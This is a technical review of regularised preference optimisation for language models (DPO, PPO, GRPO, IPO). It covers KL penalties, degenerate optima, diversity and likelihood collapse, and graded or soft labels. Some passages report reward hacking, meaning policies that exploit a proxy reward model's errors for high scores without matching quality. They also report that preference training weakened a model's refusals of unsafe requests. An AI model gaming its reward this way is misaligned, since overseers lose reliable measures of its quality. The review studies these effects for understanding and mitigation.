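# Regularised policy optimisation for learning from ranked, continuous and soft preference feedback

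## Learning a policy from preferences, and what collapse means

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model towards responses that people, or other models standing in for them, judge to be better. It comes after pre-training, when the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, when it learns to imitate good example answers. The practical reason for the extra stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), is that people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as politeness or safety rarely have a single correct answer to imitate.

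Most methods for this stage use the simplest comparison, a judgement that one answer is better than another. Judges can often give more information than that, and a growing family of methods tries to use it. With all of these methods, training a model towards what judges like can make it lose answers it should keep. The usual protection is regularisation, meaning any term or constraint that keeps the trained model near its starting point. Whether this protection works depends on the exact form of the loss.

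### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue, and a model produces four answers. Answer A is correct and clear, B is correct but clumsy, C is vague, and D blames reflections from the sea. Judges could record their views in any of these ways:

| Form of feedback | What the judges record |
|---|---|
| Hard label | A beats B |
| Ranking | A, then B, then C, then D |
| Ratings out of 10 | A 9, B 8, C 4, D 1 |
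| Soft label | 70% of judges prefer A to B |

Hard labels are cheap to collect but carry the least information. "A beats B" and "A beats D" get the same kind of label, although A was only slightly better than B and much better than D. In an example from PRISM, a dataset that Liu and colleagues use throughout their survey, models were asked to name the South African president. One answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The dataset marks the second answer as preferred, but that label doesn't show by how much.

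A ranking of four answers contains six hard labels but still no distances. Ratings give distances (the rating gap is 1 between A and B, 8 between A and D), as long as the judges use the scale consistently. Soft labels measure closeness by how much judges disagree, and disagreement is common. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, reports that when several people judged the same pairs of summaries, they agreed with each other 65% of the time in one comparison and 87% in another. Turning a seven-to-three vote into a hard label discards the disagreement, and some loss functions then treat the vote as unanimous.

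### Policies and hidden rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible responses y to a prompt x. This distribution is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions, and is usually written π(y|x). The reference policy, π_ref, is the frozen model that training starts from, normally one that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio, log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), measures how much training has changed the probability of a response. It is 0 at the start of training, 0.69 if the probability has doubled, and negative if the probability has fallen.

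To get from comparisons to a training signal, most methods assume that each response has a hidden numerical reward r(x, y) and that judges choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a reward difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Conversely, a 70% vote corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85, and a 51% vote to a difference of 0.04. Only an infinite difference gives 100%. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining item.

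The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of the reward, as Liu and colleagues stress. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. The scale of the rewards does affect predictions, which makes ratings awkward to use as rewards. If the ratings above are used directly, the model predicts that 73% of judges prefer A to B and 99.97% prefer A to D. If they are first divided by ten, it predicts 52% and 69%. The model also cannot represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists such cycles among the ways in which real preferences violate the model.

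### The objective and its optimum

Training a policy only to maximise its average reward produces a bad policy. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% the other. An accurate reward model gives the first response a slightly higher reward, so a policy that maximises reward gives that response every time. In addition, a learned reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and an unconstrained policy will move towards responses that the model scores wrongly.

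The standard objective therefore charges the policy for leaving the reference. For one prompt x it is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is an average over responses that the policy itself generates. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the policy's average log-ratio. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The strength β, a positive number, sets the price, and a larger β holds the policy closer.

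This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Written as a single average, it is

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β ]

Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm and join the denominator, which becomes π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). These products need not sum to 1, so they do not yet form a distribution. Dividing them by their sum over all possible responses, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), repairs that and defines a proper policy:

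π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective is J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

If two answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards 1 and 0, their weights at β = 1 are 0.5 · e = 1.36 and 0.5, which gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. If β drops to 0.1 with the same rewards and reference, the first answer's exponent rises from 1 to 10. Its weight is then about 22,000 times the second's, and the probabilities become 99.995% and 0.005%.

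*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, and the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The mathematics is right but offers little reassurance, since users will almost never see a response with a probability of 0.005%. The formula does guarantee a finite optimum, a definite policy at which training should stop.

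### Two routes to the optimum

Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write, so it can't be computed in practice. This rules out building π* directly, and two indirect methods have become standard.

The older method uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The trainer first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, choosing the parameters that make the observed preferences most likely under Bradley–Terry. The policy then answers prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio from the score. PPO shifts probability towards answers that did better than expected, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. The method works with any numerical reward, and the policy learns from its own current output. Its drawback is that training requires holding several large models in memory at once and generating text inside the training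 loop.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Its derivation starts from the optimum above and solves it for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The reward of a response is β times its log-ratio under the optimal policy, plus a term that nobody can compute. But that term depends on the prompt alone. Let y_w be the winner and y_l the loser of a comparison on the same prompt. In the difference r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), the term β · log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and vanishes. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference, so the probability that judges prefer y_w is

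σ( β · log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The last step puts the trainable policy π in place of the unknown π* and asks for the policy that makes the recorded verdicts most likely. Write d for the log-ratio gap, the log-ratio of y_w minus that of y_l, and h = βd. The DPO loss is then the average over the dataset of

−log σ(h)

In the worked example, log Z cancels as expected. At β = 1 the two answers, which began at 50% each, have log-ratios of 0.38 and −0.62 at the optimum. These are the true rewards of 1 and 0, each lowered by log Z = 0.62, so their difference is still exactly 1. At β = 0.1 the gap d is 10, and h is again 1. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward. They prove that, if the reference gives every response some probability, then for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward matches it up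 to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. When the task was to write positive film reviews and a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO did worse than PPO-style training in several later comparisons that Xiao and colleagues cite, so the first results do not settle which method is better.

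One weakness of the derivation is that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution, not during training, as Raheja and Pochhi note in their survey. PPO computes a KL penalty on the policy's own responses throughout training, but DPO has no such term. DPO's loss also doesn't fix the level of the log-ratios, because adding the same amount to both leaves h, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If a prompt had four possible responses and the data compared all of them, the gaps between their log-ratios and the rule that probabilities sum to 1 would determine the whole policy. But a real prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses, and the data usually cover only two of them.

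### Symbols, and how current DPO is

From here on, β is the strength of the KL penalty, d is the log-ratio gap between two responses, and h = βd is the implicit reward gap. Notation varies across papers. Liu and colleagues write τ for the KL strength, as does *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, write it as 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty. The easiest paper to misread is *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which uses β for the reciprocal of the KL strength. It trained GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service with coefficients of 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, and reports these as β values of 0.5, 2, 5 and 20. In that paper, a larger β means that the preferences have more influence and the policy is kept less close to the reference.

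DPO was still in ordinary use in 2026, though seldom as the final stage of training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, fits this description. Its preference stage combined DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. There is less evidence for the largest models. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) examined reports on 13 open-weight models of at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026, but it counted reinforcement-learning techniques, so it does not show how many of the 13 also used DPO.

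### Four kinds of collapse

Researchers use "collapse" for several failures that have different causes. Four of them matter here.

A **degenerate optimum** is a fault in the loss itself, whose minimum drives some responses to probability zero however large β is. In DPO, one hard label, "A beats B", is enough to produce it. The loss −log σ(h) is 0.69 at h = 0, 0.13 at h = 2 and 0.007 at h = 5, and it keeps falling as h grows. Each training step has a weight proportional to σ(−h), which shrinks as h grows but never reaches zero. The loss approaches its lower limit only as h goes to infinity, which forces B's probability to zero. A larger β makes h grow faster with d but doesn't change that limit. The KL-regularised objective has a finite optimum, but DPO shares it only when the labels are uncertain. If the data hold seven wins for A and three for B, the average loss has its minimum at h = 0.85,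 the reward difference that a 70% vote implies. If A wins all ten, the reward difference implied by Bradley–Terry is infinite, and no penalty stops the policy from moving towards it.

In **diversity collapse** the policy concentrates on a few responses although others are as good: asked for a name for a cat, the model offers "Luna" every time. Here the loss can be sound and the optimiser perfect. The ratio of two responses at the optimum is

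π*(A|x) / π*(B|x) = ( π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) · exp( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β )

and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common training settings make this target narrow by construction. Differences in reward enter through an exponential. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of weak regularisation, a reward difference of 0.01 produces odds of about 22,000 to 1. Equal rewards are no safeguard either, because the exponential is then 1 and the reference odds stand. If the reference wrote one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, at any β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the blame on the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

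A closely related problem is preference collapse, Xiao and colleagues' term for the near-total disregard of minority preferences. Suppose people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, the reference policy already outputs "apples" 90% of the time, and the reward model matches people's preferences exactly. At β = 1, training multiplies the reference odds of 9 by the preference odds of 2.33, so the trained policy outputs "apples" 95% of the time, which is further from the 70% preference than the reference was.

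**Likelihood displacement** occurs when preferred responses lose probability during training and responses outside the data gain it. Suppose a preferred response A and a rejected response B each start at 40%, and training leaves A at 10% and B at 0.1%. A is now a hundred times as likely as B, so the DPO loss has fallen, but almost 90% of the probability is now on responses that no judge compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced the effect with a single prompt and one-token answers. After they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. They call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Displacement was catastrophic in their larger test,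 where preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The fourth failure, **coverage collapse**, affects methods that learn from the policy's own samples. The policy becomes so unlikely to produce good responses that it stops sampling them, and so stops learning from them. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of tries needed to obtain an optimal response. They study REINFORCE, the basic algorithm underlying PPO, which raises the probability of sampled responses in proportion to their reward. They construct a problem on which the starting model needs at most six tries, but the number of tries grows exponentially as the required accuracy increases, even though the expected reward rises steadily. The result holds with a KL penalty of any strength. It does not depend on bad luck in sampling, since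 the theorem assumes exact gradients. The construction is a worst case with one prompt and a separate parameter for each response, so it proves that the failure is possible but does not show how often it happens in language models.

These failures have different sources: the loss, the target, the directions that a fixed dataset leaves unconstrained, and the path that training takes. A remedy for one can therefore leave another untouched. Raising β spreads out a target that reward differences had made narrow, but it does not help when the reference treats equally good answers unequally, and it cannot give DPO a finite optimum on a hard label. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) removes that degenerate optimum by using a loss with a finite best gap between the two answers. But this loss still constrains only the gap, not each answer's probability, and Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement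 when they trained with IPO.

Preventing one kind of collapse can work against another aim. To prevent coverage collapse, Huang and colleagues keep the penalty strong and periodically reset the reference to the latest policy, so that the model improves in short, safe steps. If each round reached its exact optimum, it would multiply the policy by another factor of exp(r/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 would then give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1, with the worked example's two answers at 99.995% and 0.005%.

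## PPO with a reward model trained on rankings and graded labels

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy on scores from a reward model, so a ranking or a grade can influence the policy only through those scores. This makes richer feedback easy to use, since only the reward model's loss must change. It also means that fitting the reward model and training the policy against it are separate problems, and either might lack a finite optimum.

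### Turning a ranking into pairs

The best-known case is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Its loss for one prompt averages over all the pairs:

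−[ 1 / (K(K − 1)/2) ] · Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the higher-ranked answer in each pair. If the model scores the four answers about the blue sky at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.21.

When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. Each answer in a nine-answer ranking belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could update the model on the same text eight times. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs in one batch solved this. It also saved computation, because the model had to process nine answers once each instead of running 36 times. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a nine-answer prompt from counting six times as much as a four-answer one. (Whether pairs preserve everything in a ranking is a question for the methods that model the whole list.)

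Even with averaging, no finite scores minimise this loss if no two rankings conflict. Doubling the scores to 6, 4, 2 and 0 keeps the order and cuts the loss to 0.07, and widening the gaps further always lowers it. In practice, disagreement between judges and short training limit the gaps. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and its team trained the reward model for only one epoch because more caused overfitting. Once training stops, the scores are finite, so the KL-regularised objective that uses them also has a finite optimum. PPO's policy objective therefore avoids the degenerate optimum of hard labels, but exaggerated score gaps still affect the policy in the same way as a smaller β.

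### Ties, grades and vote shares

InstructGPT's labelling interface encouraged ties, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped them before training. Nakano and colleagues instead kept ties as evenly split targets, according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025). The same idea covers any label Z between 0 and 1. With s = r(x, A) − r(x, B), the loss is

−Z · log σ(s) − (1 − Z) · log σ(−s)

Its slope is σ(s) − Z, which is zero when the predicted probability equals the label. The loss for a tie (Z = 0.5) is therefore lowest at s = 0, and only labels of exactly 0 or 1 still push the gap towards infinity.

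Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, analyse this loss for graded labels such as "slightly better". They point out that Llama 3's developers collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest. The one assumption their theory needs is that the average label across judges equals the share of the population that prefers A. If that share is 80% and judges can answer only 0, 0.5 or 1, the assumption holds when 60% of labels are 1 and 40% are 0.5. To bring real judges closer to it, they suggest defining "slightly better" in the instructions as "75% of people would prefer this answer".

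Under this assumption, every labelling scale gives the same expected loss, because the loss is linear in Z. Finer grades therefore reduce the noise around the expected loss without changing it. The main theorem expresses this through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random signs and appears in bounds on the gap between training and test error. The complexity with graded labels is no higher than with binary labels and no lower than with the exact population shares. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO) when its loss uses Z in this way. The theorem does not quantify the benefit.

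In the experiments, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "population shares", and the researchers sampled coarser labels from them. On RewardBench, a test outside the training distribution, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached these accuracies:

| Training labels | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% |
| Three levels | 80.2% |
| Five levels | 81.0% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% |

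The range was only half a point on data like the training set. The simulated labels satisfy the assumption by construction, so these results do not show whether human grades satisfy it.

A second experiment varied the share of ties. Without ties, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model picked the better answer 94% of the time on familiar data, but it was wildly overconfident. Its cross-entropy against the true probabilities was 6.48, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. When a quarter of the examples were ties, cross-entropy fell to 0.60. Ties had a small and inconsistent effect on RewardBench accuracy. Training on ties alone failed, as expected, since giving every answer the same score fits that data perfectly.

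Assigning 0.75 to "slightly better" is still a guess about what judges mean. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the meaning from data. Their model places thresholds along the line of possible score gaps, and the probability of a grade is

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

If the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a gap of s = 1 gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "slightly better", 20% of "about equal" and 18% of the two "worse" grades combined. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds jointly.

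Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this loss can also lack a finite optimum. If every training pair's score gap falls between the right thresholds, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. They add a penalty on the squared thresholds, which they say ensures a finite solution. It does for the middle grades, because a threshold on each side limits the gap. The top grade has a threshold only below it, so its loss, −log σ(s − highest threshold), keeps falling as the gap s grows. Unanimous "much better" labels therefore still push the scores apart without limit in a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately.

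The team trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two human-labelled datasets and tested each on two benchmarks, for 12 comparisons. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best overall score in seven, and simpler methods with hand-set numbers scored best in four. Its advantage was clearer in predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 held-out examples with seven possible grades, its prediction was within one grade of the label 72.5% of the time, against 48.7% for the best standard model with thresholds fitted afterwards. It also made fewer ranking errors than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model (282 against 433), and the average score gap in wrongly ranked pairs was 0.5 rather than 3.8. Part of that difference may only reflect a smaller scale of scores, but smaller false gaps matter when a policy is later trained to maximise those scores.

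### From scores to policy updates

PPO trains the policy in rounds while the reward model stays frozen. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the algorithm for tasks such as simulated robot control. For language models, each round has four steps.

1. **Sampling.** The current policy, π_old, answers a batch of prompts.
2. **Reward.** The reward model scores each finished answer. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains, the score usually arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.6 and the reference 0.3 costs β · log 2, or 0.014 at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. A hundred such tokens cost 1.4.
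3. **Advantage.** A second network, the value model V, predicts the reward still to come from any point in the answer. The surprise at token t is δ_t = reward_t + V(after t) − V(before t). The advantage A_t adds later surprises to the present one, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token. It is positive when things went better than V predicted.
4. **Update.** Let ρ be the token's probability under the policy in training divided by its probability under π_old. The trainer takes several gradient steps to increase the average of

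min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two limits, and ε is typically 0.2.

For a token with an advantage of 1, raising ρ to 1.1 raises the objective to 1.1, but raising ρ to 1.5 raises it only to 1.2, because there is no further gain once ρ passes 1.2. With an advantage of −1, lowering ρ below 0.8 brings no further gain. The minimum matters when an update has moved ρ in the wrong direction. If ρ has risen to 1.5 for a token with an advantage of −1, the objective is the unclipped −1.5 rather than the clipped −1.2, so the gradient still pushes ρ back down.

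Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty. Penalising the KL divergence from π_old instead of clipping scored at most 0.74.

Clipping compares the policy with its version from the previous round, so changes within the clipping limit can accumulate. A token whose probability starts at 1% and grows by a fifth each round reaches 38% after 20 rounds without crossing that limit. InstructGPT trained for 500 rounds, with 256,000 sampled answers in batches of 512. Clipping therefore slows the policy's change, but the KL penalty to the reference determines where the policy ends up, because the reference stays fixed. The penalty is only a weak guard against a single very large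 update.

The KL penalty does not always prevent PPO from harming performance on other tasks. After PPO, InstructGPT did worse on reading-comprehension tests such as SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times the default, but this did not undo the damage, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pre-training text into the updates repaired the damage. A plausible reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the prompts used in PPO, so it does little to constrain behaviour elsewhere.

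### Scoring a group of answers

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the end. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, replaces it with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. The trainer samples a group, scores every answer, and gives all tokens of answer i the advantage

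A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO is otherwise similar to PPO and uses the same clipping. If the ratings of the four blue-sky answers (9, 8, 4 and 1) serve as rewards, the advantages are 1.09, 0.78, −0.47 and −1.41. GRPO therefore uses the differences between ratings as well as their order, but dividing all the ratings by ten doesn't change the advantages.

But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between scores. Ratings of 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so four nearly equal answers change the policy about as strongly as four very different ones. Dividing by a standard deviation of s has the same effect as replacing β with βs for that prompt, so the KL penalty becomes weak when the scores hardly differ.

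Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 64 answers per question and β = 0.04. It reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. Reinforcement learning made the majority vote over several attempts more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was correct. Shao and colleagues conclude that training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find.

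### When the reward model is wrong

A finite optimum is useful only if it is an optimum of the right thing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested this with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its verdicts to train smaller proxy models, trained policies on the proxies with PPO, and tracked the gold score. It first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curve

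gold gain = d · (a − b · log d)

fitted well, with constants a and b that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at log d = a/b. On this curve, a policy loses everything it gained by the time its KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

Most of these runs used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at any given KL divergence did not improve. The policy settled earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, an effect they describe as equivalent to early stopping. They warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds, β limits how much the policy exploits the proxy's errors only by limiting how far it moves from the initial policy.

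*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also found similar reward hacking (high scores without matching quality) at every KL weight it tested, from 0 to 0.1. It trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, then assessed the results with a stronger judge. Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

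Changing the reference seems to help more than changing β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy worked better than using a weaker penalty from the start. The paper explains this by suggesting that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

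### How trainers estimate the penalty

The exact KL divergence is a sum over all possible answers, so trainers estimate it from samples. They commonly use one of two formulas, which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare. With u = π_ref/π for a sampled token, they are

K1 = −log u and K3 = u − 1 − log u

Suppose the policy picks between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.56 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 for both. Both estimators average 0.192 under the policy, but K3 is far less noisy, which explains its popularity.

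Training depends on the gradient of the penalty, however, and there the two formulas part ways. When the policy changes, the average changes for two reasons: the estimate for each sample shifts, and the policy draws different samples. An estimate placed in the loss captures only the shift in each sample's value. An estimate subtracted from the reward captures only the change in what the policy draws. For K1 the former averages to zero, so K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, and K1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty at all. Shah and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics with all four combinations:

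| Estimator and place | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

GRPO, as Shao and colleagues defined it, puts K3 in the loss. The resulting gradient is that of a different penalty, the divergence of the reference from the policy, computed token by token. This penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of any token the reference might produce approaches zero, so it changes the optimum. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, suppose each answer is a single token. At β = 0.1, the worse answer has a probability of 0.005% under the standard objective, but 4.8% with K3 in the loss and unnormalised rewards.

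At β = 0.05, using K1 in the reward gave higher average scores than using K3 in the loss. Relative to the lower score, the gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. In both stable set-ups, a smaller β gave higher accuracy on the training task.

### PPO against DPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same five preference datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average across six benchmark categories. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. On the best dataset, the averages were 62.2 for PPO and 61.0 for DPO.

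The choice of data mattered much more, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points.

Some of PPO's lead probably comes from learning on fresh samples. Shao and colleagues isolated this factor by fine-tuning a small model on its own correct answers, drawn either from the starting model or from the current one. The two versions performed similarly early in training, but the one with fresh samples did clearly better later. These comparisons measure benchmark scores, not how varied the policy's answers are, so they cannot show which method better resists diversity collapse.

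### Training without the penalty

Several recent recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues name DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which both rely on clipping alone. The report on *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also writes GRPO's objective without a KL term, but only in its background section, which is weak evidence of how the team trained the model. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), a variant of GRPO, omits the term for simplicity and to save memory, since the penalty requires a copy of the reference model. Dropping the penalty is easier to defend when a program checks answers against a known solution, because that kind of reward is harder to exploit than a learned one.

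Setting β = 0, however, removes the reference policy from the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. The objective also no longer has a unique optimum. If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one 0, a policy that always writes the same correct solution is as good as one that varies among hundreds of correct solutions. Which of these policies training produces depends on the optimisation path and on when training stops.

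Small penalties can visibly change that path. Shah and colleagues found that runs sampling from an outdated copy of the policy failed without a penalty but were stable with β = 0.005. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rose during training on tasks with rare rewards unless the loss penalised divergence from the policy that had produced the samples. Because that penalty's reference policy keeps changing, it works more like clipping than like an anchor to a fixed policy.

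*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a small Gemma model to write database queries, shows the policy narrowing most clearly. Without a KL penalty, the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its choices are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. With β at 0.005 for 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising. The schedule sets β to zero after step 80, so nothing in the objective then keeps the policy from narrowing.

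## Identity preference optimisation and labels that are always certain

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the policy on a reward model's scores, which are finite once the reward model stops training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so with a single hard label its loss has no minimum at any finite log-ratio gap d. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues traced this problem to the way DPO turns preferences into rewards, and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to remove it, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024).

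### Why the data look certain

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of p implies a reward difference of log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of winning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that, when the model holds, DPO has the same optimum as an objective that maximises average log-odds minus a KL penalty with weight β. Log-odds change fastest near 0% and 100%. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% increases them about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and at 100% they are infinite. The optimal policy's odds of producing the loser rather than the winner contain the factor exp(−(reward difference)/β), which is then zero for every positive β.

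Few questions have an answer that everybody prefers, but a small sample can easily look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three judges will all agree 52% of the time, and a single judge's verdict will always look unanimous. Adding new pairs with one verdict each doesn't help, and many preference datasets are built this way. The fault also extends beyond pairs. Under DPO, the probability of any answer that has lost at least once and never won goes to zero, and this includes most losing answers in a typical dataset.

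PPO avoids this problem partly by accident. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the reward model's underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference, and DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, describe the whole set of degenerate optima. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair, and that the policy can set each answer's probability separately. Then the DPO loss reaches its lower limit, for any β, exactly when every loser's probability goes to zero and every winner keeps some probability above zero, however small. If A beat B on the blue-sky prompt, a policy that always answers A reaches this limit, but so does one that answers A 0.1% of the time, never answers B, and writes gibberish otherwise.

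The assumption of separate probabilities is unrealistic, since a language model's parameters affect many answers at once. But a model with billions of parameters, trained with one label per pair, comes fairly close to satisfying it. Fisch and colleagues write that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but "cannot alter the final destination".

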